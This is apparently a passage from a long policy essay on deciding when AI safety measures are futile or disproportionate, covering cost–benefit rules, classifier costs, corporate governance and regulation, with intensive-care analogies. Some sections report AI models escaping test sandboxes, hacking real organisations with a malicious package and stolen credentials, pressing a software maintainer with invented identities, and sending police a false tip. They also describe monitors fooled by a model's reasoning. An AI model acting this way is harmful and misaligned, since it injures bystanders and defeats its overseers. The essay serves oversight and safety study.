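British safety law is more demanding. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a miner's widow sued his employer after the side of an underground road collapsed and killed him. The law excused the Board only if preventing the collapse had not been "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith held that to use this excuse, an employer had to show that the sacrifice needed to avert the risk was in "gross disproportion" to it. Engineers now speak of keeping a risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

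The court did not say how large a disproportion counts as gross, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, has never set a number. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the HSE suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers and up to ten for high risks to the public. With a factor of three, the ceiling in the example is $60 million, so the company has to keep the $50 million measure.

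Both verdicts depend on the $10 billion, which for most AI harms is little better than a guess.

| Cost of the harm | Yearly benefit | Plain cost–benefit verdict | Ceiling at a factor of three | Gross-disproportion verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $10 million | Drop | $30 million | Drop |
| $10 billion | $20 million | Drop | $60 million | Keep |
| $30 billion | $60 million | Keep | $180 million | Keep |

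Plain cost–benefit analysis justifies the measure if the harm would be at least $25 billion, and the British rule does so from about $8.3 billion. Estimates of the harm from an AI disaster can easily differ by far more than this threefold gap. If the disaster killed a million people, and each death counted as $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use, the measure would be worth $20 billion a year and would easily pass either test. Two people who disagree about whether to keep the measure may therefore mistake a disagreement about how bad the disaster would be for one about how cautious to be.

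A reviewer can check whether a dispute over the size of the harm matters by running the calculation for the full range of seriously defended estimates. For harms between $5 billion and $30 billion, a measure with the same effect passes both tests at every estimate if it costs $5 million and fails both at every estimate if it costs $200 million, so the dispute matters only for costs in between.

The burden of proof may matter more than the factor of three. If nobody can estimate the harm, ordinary cost–benefit analysis can't determine whether to keep a measure. Under the British rule the measure stays, because the employer has not shown that its cost is grossly disproportionate. The Coal Board had cited the expense of shoring up every road in every mine, but the court considered only the roads that needed support. An AI company that wants to drop a safeguard should likewise have to estimate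 the cost of the cheapest version that would work.

British regulators also consider some risks too high to accept, whatever it would cost to reduce them. Under HSE guidance from 2001, the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it exceeds one in 5,000 a year. At $10 million a death, a $10 billion harm is equivalent to 1,000 deaths, and a 0.8 per cent chance is one in 125. The operator of a chemical plant with those figures would have to keep the $50 million measure and do much more to reduce the risk.

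A limit on each person's average risk can permit a substantial chance of a mass disaster. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) recounts that Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people. A 0.8 per cent chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people averages eight deaths a year. In a country the size of Britain, that is about 0.1 deaths per million people, far below Starr's limit. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether a threshold applies to individual risk or to the risk of large accidents.

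Of the two standards, the British one is closer to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, developers decide in advance what level of each large-scale risk they will accept, allow a safety margin, and do not proceed with a model that exceeds that limit. Like the British limit on intolerable risks, this limit applies however expensive it is to meet. The Code also calls for effort in proportion to the risk, but it has no rule of gross disproportion. Developers write their own acceptance criteria, so a company that accepted a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $10 billion harm would not need the measure in the example.

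### How the price of a classifier fell

A judgment that a measure costs too much can quickly become outdated. Anthropic had sharply cut the cost of its classifiers by January 2025, and a year later *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described an even cheaper successor.

| | Prototype | January 2025 version | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of traffic |
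| Extra computing | More than the January 2025 version | 23.7% | About 1% |

The prototype's classifiers were copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded, with extra training. For the January version, Anthropic built them from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained them on many more kinds of harmless request, and reset their refusal thresholds.

The successor saves most of its computing by running a full classifier only when a simpler check, called a "linear probe", gives a high score, which happens in about 5.5 per cent of traffic. The probe takes the internal numbers the model produces while writing a reply, multiplies them by fixed weights and adds them up to score how harmful the conversation looks. This takes almost no extra computing, since the model has to produce the numbers anyway. Cunningham and colleagues put the overhead at 3.5 per cent of the earlier generation's. If that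 generation added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model, the new one adds about 0.8 per cent, which is close to Anthropic's figure of about 1 per cent.

The fall in refusals is less clear than it appears in the table. The 0.38 points come from a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic says the increase was not statistically significant. That version also covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider set of weapons, the refusal rate was about 1.74 per cent, which is fairer to compare with the prototype's 44 per cent. The successor's 0.05 per cent was measured over a month of real traffic, while it ran silently in the background. Cunningham and colleagues also tested their own version of the older design, which had a refusal rate of only 0.073 per cent, so most of the apparent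 improvement from 0.38 to 0.05 probably has causes other than the new design.

An average refusal rate can also hide how unevenly refusals affect users. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry. If one conversation in 1,000 concerns research close to the forbidden topics, and all of the 0.05 per cent falls there, the classifier refuses half of those conversations. Some of the refusals will be correct, but a toxicologist would still be refused far more often than the average suggests.

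The new system's lower cost would be no gain if it no longer gave protection. Paid testers found one serious weakness in it in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. Cunningham and colleagues call the new system the most robust that they tested. But one weakness in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.4 per 100,000, which is higher than the older design's observed rate of 1.9. There is no sign in these tests that the cheaper system is worse, but there were too few attempts to show that it is better.

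The change in price is large enough to reverse a verdict. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year running its models, and a classifier brings the $20 million benefit from the earlier example. At 23.7 per cent of that spending, the classifier costs $237 million and fails even the British test, but at 1 per cent it costs $10 million and passes both tests. Anyone who rejects a measure as too expensive should therefore record the price at which they would accept it, so that engineers have a target and the next reviewer knows when to reconsider.

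### Tests that broke into real companies

Some measures cause harm themselves. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing records of 141,006 runs of its hacking tests, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that in six runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

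The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models' prompt described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. Mythos 5 then used credentials stolen from that company to get further into its systems.

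Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It had reason not to abandon them permanently, even though a safety test that attacks bystanders may do more harm than good. The tests measure how well a model can hack, which the company needs to know to choose safeguards before a release, and the damage came from an open connection that the tests were never supposed to have.

Anthropic therefore set conditions for running the tests again. The sandbox has no internet access by default, and testers check that it is sealed before every evaluation. The prompt states which targets are allowed. Testers confirm that the task has a solution, because a model that cannot solve a task as given tends to look for a way around it. A monitor watches each run and stops it if the model goes beyond what is allowed. Outside testers had resumed work under these rules by 31 August. Since the tests could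 be run without the harm, nobody had to decide whether they were worth it.

Sometimes a measure can prevent harm only by also removing something people wanted to keep. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model attacked a real software project on the code-hosting site GitHub, inventing identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting malicious code. The attempt failed. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the run from one point in the record, the model began the attack again in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. Sealing the sandbox would have prevented the attack, but it would also have removed the internet access that the testers had chosen to include.

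In October Anthropic restricted live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes the incidents behind the decision, including one in which a model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a homicide, which the police system marked as spam. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*, the restrictions will last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The company has also discontinued some public evaluations or moved them offline. A test of how a model behaves on live websites is much less informative offline, so in these cases Anthropic gave up some information to avoid harm that it considers minor. That may well be right for a few months, while the company tests its new blocking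 tools, but it would be harder to defend as a permanent rule because customers will keep using the models on live websites.

### The argument that safety measures make disasters worse

The rock climber with her chalk stands for a much more general objection to safety measures. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue from four premises:

1. Certain failure: an AI system will at some point cause a disaster, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
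2. Getting worse: the more powerful they expect the system to be when it first fails, the worse they expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: they expect the system to be more powerful at its first failure if people install safety measures than if they don't.
4. Common decency: nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that nobody should install the safety measures. Few readers will want to reject the fourth premise, so whether the argument succeeds depends on the other three.

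Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne give three reasons to doubt this. First, every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. Second, near-perfect safety requires increasingly precise control, which destruction does not. Third, even if AI helps defenders as much as it helps to cause harm, the balance will fluctuate, and one moment when defenders are behind is enough for a disaster.

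These are reasons to expect an eventual failure, but they don't make it certain, and modest doubt can change the answer. Suppose that without a measure the system is sure to fail and kill 10,000 people. With the measure, it either never fails or fails later, when it is powerful enough to kill 30,000. The measure lowers the expected number of deaths only if it has a better than two-in-three chance of preventing the disaster altogether. That is a high bar, and the philosophers are right to be unimpressed by a measure with a 5 per cent chance of success.

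The second premise is weaker, because it ranks outcomes by the first disaster alone. Suppose a disaster in year 1 would kill 10,000 people, one in year 2 would kill 20,000, and so on as the system grows more powerful. Without safety measures, a disaster happens every year, and 100,000 people die over four years. If safety measures limit disasters to years 2 and 4, 60,000 die. The first disaster is then twice as bad, as the philosophers predict, but 40,000 fewer people die in total.

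They consider a similar case, in which a terrorist is going to destroy a village, a town and a city, and someone can save only the village. They agree that the village should be saved, but reply that losing it might lead the town to protect itself, in which case saving the village might do more harm than good. With the figures above, if the first disaster always led governments to shut the technology down, 10,000 people would die without safety measures and 20,000 with them. The objection therefore depends on whether a small disaster would make people stop. The philosophers give little reason to think it would, and they call it somewhat naive to hope that a first failure, even a severe one, would end the climbing for good.

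The third premise does not hold for every measure. A legal limit on how powerful a system may become lowers its power at the first failure. Stockpiled medicines need not affect the system. The philosophers don't object to ordinary measures that limit damage, provided that these don't encourage faster development, but they worry that such measures might make the timing of failures more variable. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage. A failure that is equally likely in year 3 or year 7 does (9 + 49)/2 = 29 on average, although its average date is the same.

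The premise is most plausible for measures that let a developer do something it would otherwise have considered too dangerous. Sharma and colleagues, for example, describe their goal as safeguards that allow the wide release of models with advanced scientific abilities. In invented figures for Clymer and colleagues' model, an AI assistant adds 280 deaths a year without safeguards and 60 with them. The safeguards save 220 lives a year if the developer would have released the assistant anyway, but if it would have held the assistant back, they enable a release that adds 60 deaths a year. A reviewer can apply this version of the objection to any measure by asking what the developer would do without it, which doesn't require a view about whether disaster is inevitable.

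### False assurance

People who trust a measure too much may take risks they would otherwise have avoided. A measure that lowers the chance of harm from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent is an improvement. But if managers believe it halves the risk, and so drop another safeguard that was keeping the chance 0.3 percentage points lower, the chance of harm rises to 1.1 per cent, which is higher than it was before the new measure.

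Safety tests can mislead in this way if they measure something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether scores on safety benchmarks simply follow a model's general ability. For dozens of language models, they combined each model's scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then checked how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

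Scores on many of the benchmarks closely followed capability, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. For calibration, meaning whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, one common measure closely followed capability and another did not. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models did worse from a safety point of view because they knew more.

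A safety benchmark that closely tracks general ability can still be useful, since a model that tells fewer falsehoods is better whatever the reason. But a rising score is poor evidence that the developer's safety work is effective. Suppose a company's truthfulness score rises from 50 to 60, while other models of the same ability, without the company's special training, average 58. The training can then account for about two of the ten points. If the company credited it with all ten, that would be what Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They measured their correlations on the models of the time, so a reviewer would need to repeat the comparison with current ones.

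Khlaaf and Myers West made a related criticism about language the following year. They argue that AI companies have borrowed engineering terms such as "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, but left out the agreed thresholds that give the terms their force. This, they say, creates a "veneer of safety". They write mainly about military uses, and they argue from history and definitions without measuring whether anyone took greater risks as a result. A reviewer can still use their criticism to ask any company that presents a safety case what failure rate it would count as unsafe.

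The hacking tests of 2026 are a more concrete example. In a September assessment of the break-ins, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution, so it was a mistake to read the audits as covering such situations. When Anthropic built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

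Anthropic also gave some false assurance of its own. In July it described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion, and it regretted making such strong claims based on what they said. One of its newer monitors, which checks a model's written reasoning for reckless behaviour after a run, has the same weakness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. The monitors that block actions during a run did catch such behaviour reliably.

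None of this is a good reason to stop auditing. False assurance arises when people conclude too much from an audit, and a developer can reduce it with little effort by listing the situations the audit did not cover. Anthropic has now added the missing exercise to its tests and expects that other gaps remain.

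## Who decides, and how the decision is reviewed

Intensive-care doctors can refuse, on their own authority, a treatment that cannot work. If a treatment would work but they think the result is not worth having, the profession now expects them to follow a fair procedure instead of deciding alone.

The same division suits AI safety measures. Judging a measure "strictly futile" requires experts and someone to check their work, while judging it "disproportionate" requires people who can speak for those it protects. Judging it "futile in practice" requires both groups, because experts measure the success rate but someone else should set the threshold for calling it futile.

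### The procedure in intensive care

Bosslet and colleagues recommend a process for disputes over potentially inappropriate treatment that talking has failed to resolve. *Futility Recast*, an essay on the statement, lists its seven steps:

1. Bring in expert consultants to continue the negotiation while the process runs.
2. Tell the family about the process.
3. Get an independent second medical opinion.
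4. Have a hospital committee from several professions review the case.
5. Offer the family the chance to move the patient to another hospital.
6. Tell the family how to appeal outside the hospital, generally to a court.
7. Carry out the decision.

The second opinion can catch a mistaken prognosis. The committee and the court are there for cases where the doctor is right about the medicine but has substituted their own idea of a good life for the patient's.

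When a patient's heart has stopped, there is no time for committee review. If clinicians can't complete all seven steps in time and are highly certain that the treatment is outside accepted practice, the statement says they need not provide it, though they should still seek as much oversight as the situation allows. *Defining futile and potentially inappropriate interventions* goes further and says they should refuse.

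AI companies sometimes face emergencies too. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it learned that they had broken into real organisations. A company can usually reverse such a suspension, so one officer can safely order it, provided that it lapses after perhaps 14 days unless a full review confirms it. An emergency suspension with no expiry date can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

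There is little evidence on how well such procedures work. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines on Adult End-of-Life Care in the ICU* suggest that hospitals adopt policies for these conflicts, but rate the certainty of the evidence as low. Handling conflicts informally also has problems. In *Pediatric Intensive Care Unit Conflict Management Perspectives Among Physician and Nurse Leaders*, a nursing director said it usually meant following the recommendations of one influential senior doctor.

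### Texas tries it out

Texas wrote a similar procedure into law in 1999. Its Advance Directives Act protects doctors from legal action if they withdraw life-sustaining treatment against a family's wishes, as long as the hospital follows certain steps. Under the original version, the hospital gave the family 48 hours' notice of an ethics committee meeting, invited them to it and gave them a written report. If the committee sided with the doctors, the hospital had to help look for another one willing to continue the treatment. After ten days without success, it could withdraw the treatment. A judge could give the family more time but could not overturn the decision.

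According to *Futility Recast*, only 22 of 974 ethics consultations about futility, or about 2 per cent, had ended with doctors withdrawing treatment unilaterally by 2005. Robert Fine, a Texas doctor who defends the Act, says it gives these disputes a framework they lack elsewhere. But the low figure could mean that the consultations helped people agree, or that families gave up once they knew the hospital would win.

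There was often little hope of finding another hospital. In 2007 more than 30 hospitals refused to take Emilio Gonzales, a toddler with a fatal disease of the nervous system. *Futility Recast*, written from experience of intensive care, calls the chance of finding a willing hospital "vanishingly small", because most specialists will agree with the first doctor and administrators don't want to give up a bed.

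The case of Tinslee Lewis, born with a severe heart defect, put more pressure on legislators. The Texas Tribune's *New Texas law increases hospital notice before removing patients from life support* (2023) recounts that her doctors planned to withdraw life support in November 2019 and that her mother fought them in court with the governor's support. An appeals court blocked the withdrawal, and she went home in 2022. Her case shows how much can depend on whether a court can do more than grant a few extra days. The two sides disagreed about whether the treatment was worth its burdens, and her survival doesn't show that it was.

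Legislators amended the Act in 2023 after doctors, hospitals and patients' advocates had negotiated for hundreds of hours, according to a Texas Legislature analysis. Families now get seven days' notice of the committee meeting instead of 48 hours, and 25 days instead of ten to find another hospital (Texas Hospital Association, 2023). The committee may not count a patient's disability against treatment, and hospitals must report data to the state's health commission. The Act had no reporting requirement before then, so much of what people knew about its effects came from figures that Fine had collected from hospitals himself.

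### Whether a fair process is enough

Robert Truog, who co-wrote the 2015 statement, had earlier criticised the Texas law because its due process was "more illusory than real". He feared that committees would rubber-stamp decisions to override families whose requests seemed unreasonable to clinicians. Critics point out that committee members are likely to be doctors at the same hospital who think much like the doctors whose decision they review. The 2015 statement partly addresses this by calling for independent opinions and the option of asking a court to reverse the decision, but going to court is slow and expensive.

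A deeper objection would apply even to a perfectly run committee. Suppose twelve careful, independent people all think permanent unconsciousness is worse than death, and the mother of the child they are deciding about disagrees. Being outnumbered gives her no reason to think she is mistaken.

Defenders of process reply that people who will never agree about values still need a way to decide. Norman Daniels and James Sabin's version, "accountability for reasonableness", requires decision-makers to publish their reasons, use only reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, hear appeals, and have someone enforce these conditions. *Accountability for reasonableness and criteria for admission, triage and discharge* applies these conditions to Brazil's 2016 national rules on admission to intensive care and finds that the rules set no standard way to appeal.

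A procedure can't turn a value judgement into a fact, but somebody will make the judgement anyway, and without a procedure it will probably be the most senior person present. A process is worth having if it could have decided in favour of the people who lost, and anyone can check this by counting its past decisions. If a committee has sided with management in all of its last 50 cases, its true rate of disagreement could be zero or, by the rule of three, as high as 6 per cent. Such a record could mean that management has excellent judgement or that the committee isn't independent.

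Texas also limited which reasons the committee may use. An AI company could likewise forbid its reviewers to count lost revenue as evidence that a measure doesn't work. They should instead weigh it openly as one of the measure's costs.

The objection is more serious for AI because the people a safety measure protects can't attend the meeting. A company can appoint someone to argue for them, with access to the same evidence as the managers and the right to appeal to the board. This person is a poor substitute for a mother at a patient's bedside, but appointing one is better than leaving the decision entirely to people who would save money by dropping the measure.

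### Who can drop a measure inside a company

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped testing its models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, a risk its safety framework had previously covered. No outside body had to approve the change. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about the revised framework. Several praised OpenAI for publishing it and for its clearer categories of risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular use).

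Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership approves or rejects its recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Terms that OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025 give the committee formal authority to require safeguards and even to halt a release that the company's own thresholds would allow.

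OpenAI has since added more checks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. But it says only that the advisory group "may" review the results, so an outsider can't tell which decisions reach the group.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to develop or release as a result. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the company's directors and whose members have no financial stake in it. The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report only if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. A claim that a measure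 is conditionally futile therefore gets more scrutiny at Anthropic than a claim that it never works or costs too much.

In its policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, so weakening them would probably require a policy change, which the board must approve after consulting the Trust. For any other measure described in a Risk Report, Anthropic will either keep to the description or disclose noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. Reports come out every three to six months, so the public may not hear of a change for half a year.

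The first version of Anthropic's policy specified tests in advance. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced them with a general duty to show that a model is far enough from each threshold, partly because the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The change makes it easier to replace tests that are no longer useful, but also easier to drop tests because they are inconvenient.

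Anthropic has several checks on its own decisions. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. The Trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic must get an outside review if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version has so much removed that readers can't judge the report's conclusions. But reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and have 30 days to comment, so Anthropic may have already carried out its decision by the time they comment. Williams and Freund note that the system still depends largely on what Anthropic reports about itself.

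Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve the company's response when a model comes close to a dangerous level of capability, and outsiders have no vote.

### What outsiders can do about it

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself. If a test gives it serious and substantiated concern about a large-scale risk, it can require the developer to add safeguards or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice also send the AI Office their safety frameworks and any updates, so it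 can object when a developer removes a measure.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them choose the safeguards. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't have to persuade anyone that the reasons are good. The law also gives developers an incentive to write vaguely. A company that promises "a classifier that screens every request for help with biological weapons" would have to explain removing the classifier or be in violation, while one that promises only "appropriate safeguards" may be able to remove it without telling anyone.

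New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same approach. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Legislators also turned to outside auditors in 2026, in Illinois's SB 315 and other bills. An auditor can find in non-public records that a company has switched off a filter it promised to keep. The auditor's report will protect the filter only if someone has the power and the duty to act on it. An auditor who checks compliance also has no grounds to object if the company withdrew the promise before switching off the filter.

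The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is even weaker, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

| | Require a measure | Question its removal | Learn of its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, if it has serious and substantiated concern about a large-scale risk | Yes, with documents and its own tests | Yes, if the developer's framework changes |
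| California, under SB 53 | No, except to enforce the developer's own promises | Only if the developer broke its framework | Within 30 days, if the change to the framework is material |
| New York, from January 2027 | No, except to enforce the developer's own promises | Only if the developer broke its framework | Through the framework and reports to the new office |
| Outside auditors | No | Yes, by comparing practice with promises | Yes, if they have access to the records |
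| White House accord | No | Only through the company's own auditor and board | Only if the company or its auditor discloses it |

OpenAI (2026) has published a separate governance framework to show how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements, and says its internal practices go further. Outsiders have the least control over these additional practices, because a company may not have to answer to anyone if it drops a practice that no law requires.

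### Who gains from each verdict

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs, which would be $200 million a year on a $1 billion bill. A company in that position would save the money if it judged the monitoring futile and dropped it, whether or not the judgment was correct.

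People who defend a measure may have an interest in keeping it too. A firm that sells monitoring software loses a customer if the software proves useless, and a researcher who has spent five years on a technique may lose a grant and their reputation. Organisations paid to test models have little reason to announce that testing no longer works. The developer may also want to keep a measure that does nothing if it is cheap and looks good in a press release.

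A German policy statement, *Limits to the appropriateness of intensive care*, tells clinicians to check whether competing interests might be influencing their assessment. That is good advice, but people are poor at noticing their own bias. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers are more useful because others can check whether Anthropic follows them. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers must have no family, romantic or household ties to anyone there. Anthropic also says that the organisation's income and reputation should not depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies.

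These rules deal mainly with reviewers who would be too lenient toward the developer. A reviewer with no stake in Anthropic might earn most of its income from selling safety tests to other companies, and so judge the tests too favorably. It should disclose that income as well. A company can reduce both problems by paying the same fee whatever the verdict and by letting someone other than the managers who pay for the measure decide whether to rehire the reviewer.

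Whoever decides whether a measure is futile can also have its supporters and critics design the trial together. In a test of software that detects sabotage, for example, the vendor and a sceptic could first agree what catch rate would count as success, then each choose half of the acts of sabotage to plant. If either later called the test unfair, they would have to explain why they had agreed to it.

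A company shouldn't rely on an AI model's own analysis to decide whether to stop monitoring that model. Anthropic anticipates in its policy that AI systems might one day do much of the research behind risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence.

### Claims that come too early

The economist Albert Hirschman examined two centuries of arguments against reform in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). One of them, which he called the futility thesis, is that a reform will fail to "make a dent" because it leaves the deeper causes of a problem untouched. Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto, for instance, argued that giving everyone the vote would change little because a small elite always rules.

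Hirschman thought people tend to claim too soon that a reform is futile. They treat its first disappointing results as final and leave no time to learn from those results and correct the reform. He also thought such claims could have effects of their own. In his view, Mosca and Pareto helped weaken Italy's young democratic institutions before the rise of fascism by scorning them.

The warning applies well to AI safety. Someone who judged Anthropic's classifiers by the prototype, before engineers reduced how often it refused requests, could have declared the whole approach hopeless. The claim that "attackers will always find a way round it" is a futility thesis in Hirschman's sense, and it has been a poor way to predict how long attackers take.

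Hirschman accepted that claims of futility can be true, and noticing that an argument has a familiar form doesn't refute it. He also described habits of thought on the reformers' side, including the claim that only immediate action can prevent a disaster. Advocates of a safety measure can misuse his book by treating every critic as a reactionary. A critic who called OpenAI's text detector useless as grounds for accusing students, for example, was right.

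To judge whether a claim of futility is premature, a reviewer can ask whether anyone has had the time and money to repair the measure since it first failed. A measure that has failed again after a serious attempt at repair deserves much less patience than one that first failed last month. No second attempt is needed if a valid proof shows that the measure cannot work.

### Who has to prove what

Reviewers often have to decide before the evidence is conclusive, and the result then depends on who has to prove their case. Suppose a measure costs a company $10 million a year. If it works, it spares the public $40 million a year in expected harm. If it doesn't, it does nothing. With p as the chance that it works, keeping it is worthwhile on average when

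p × 40 > 10

so the break-even chance is 25 per cent. Suppose that the best estimate of p is 40 per cent.

| Rule | Decision at 40 per cent | Who bears the error if the decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates must be 90 per cent sure that the measure works | Drop | The public, which suffers harm that the measure would have prevented |
| The more likely view wins | Drop | The public |
| Keep the measure if p is above the break-even chance | Keep | The company and its customers, who pay for something useless |
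| The company must be 90 per cent sure that the measure doesn't work | Keep | The company and its customers |

Dropping the measure saves the company $10 million a year and costs the public $16 million on average. The second rule treats the two errors as equally bad, even though in this case wrongly dropping the measure loses $30 million a year and wrongly keeping it loses $10 million.

The break-even rule gives the best average result if the estimates are honest, but often only the company can run the trials that would improve them. The company gains by not running trials if advocates have to prove that the measure works, but has a reason to run them if it has to prove that the measure doesn't. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove a measure, at least when that party also controls the evidence. British safety law similarly makes the employer show that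 a precaution costs too much.

Companies can fairly object that this rule lets useless measures pile up. Twenty measures that each add 1 per cent to computing costs together add about a fifth, and staff who have to work around twenty useless checks may stop taking the useful ones seriously. The burden of proof should therefore be one that a company can meet. If 300 planted acts of sabotage would be enough to settle the question, the reviewer should say so and accept the result.

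A stricter rule makes the developer show that the whole system is safe before going further. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because the behaviour of AI models is harder to predict than that of aircraft. Under such a rule, the developer and its would-be customers bear the consequences when a safe system is delayed. If a monitor proves useless, the developer can drop it, but has to show that the system is safe without it.

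According to InfoCom (2026), OpenAI's leaders have proposed that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed limit on capability. They did not specify how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would play. Requiring a developer to prove that its safeguards are adequate has little effect if the developer also judges the proof. Under the EU's rules, the Commission is an independent judge, but it needs a serious and substantiated concern before it can require a safeguard, which puts some of the burden of proof back on the regulator.

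Whichever rule applies, a company should leave a disputed measure running until the review ends, unless the measure is itself causing harm. Otherwise, managers who want to drop the measure can keep it off by slowing the review. Texas similarly requires doctors to continue disputed treatment while the family looks for another hospital.

### What to write down

A written decision lets later reviewers see what the company knew at the time and whether its explanation has since changed. The example below is for the hypothetical $10 million software that would pay for itself if it caught 1 per cent of sabotage by AI agents.

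| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Aim | Catch at least 1 per cent of sabotage by the company's coding agents |
| Verdict | Futile in practice, for version 3 of the software and the agents in use in December 2026 |
| Evidence | It caught none of 300 varied acts of planted sabotage, so its catch rate is probably below 1 per cent. The vendor chose half of the acts |
| Dissent | One engineer thinks the planted acts were subtler than real sabotage would be |
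| Replacement | Two people review every change to security code, starting a month before the software goes off |
| What would reopen it | A new version catches at least five of 100 fresh acts, or the company finds real sabotage that version 3 flags when run on the records. Review by June 2027 in any case |

The record should also list the people who made the decision, what each stood to gain, and the burden-of-proof rule they used.

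The engineer's dissent is useful because it suggests the next test. If real sabotage is cruder than the planted kind, the engineer was right and the company should reconsider. Leaving the software unreplaced can be reasonable if it caught nothing, but someone should still record that there is no replacement and estimate how much risk the company is now accepting.

People tend not to state which finding would reopen the case, perhaps because critics could then hold them to it. The finding has to be a result that somebody could produce. "Significant technical progress" is too vague, since the company can always say that progress hasn't been significant enough. Someone also has to be looking for the finding. If the company dissolves the team that worked on the software, nobody will notice a better version, and the June review will have nothing new to consider.

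In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that time pressure and AI-written documents can produce a coherent safety argument that no responsible person understands. They propose that the decision-maker sign a statement claiming to understand the decision, how people have framed it, the system in its setting, and the argument that the system is safe. The decision-maker would then have to show that they can explain each of these, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. The decision-maker would also list what they don't understand and whether it matters.

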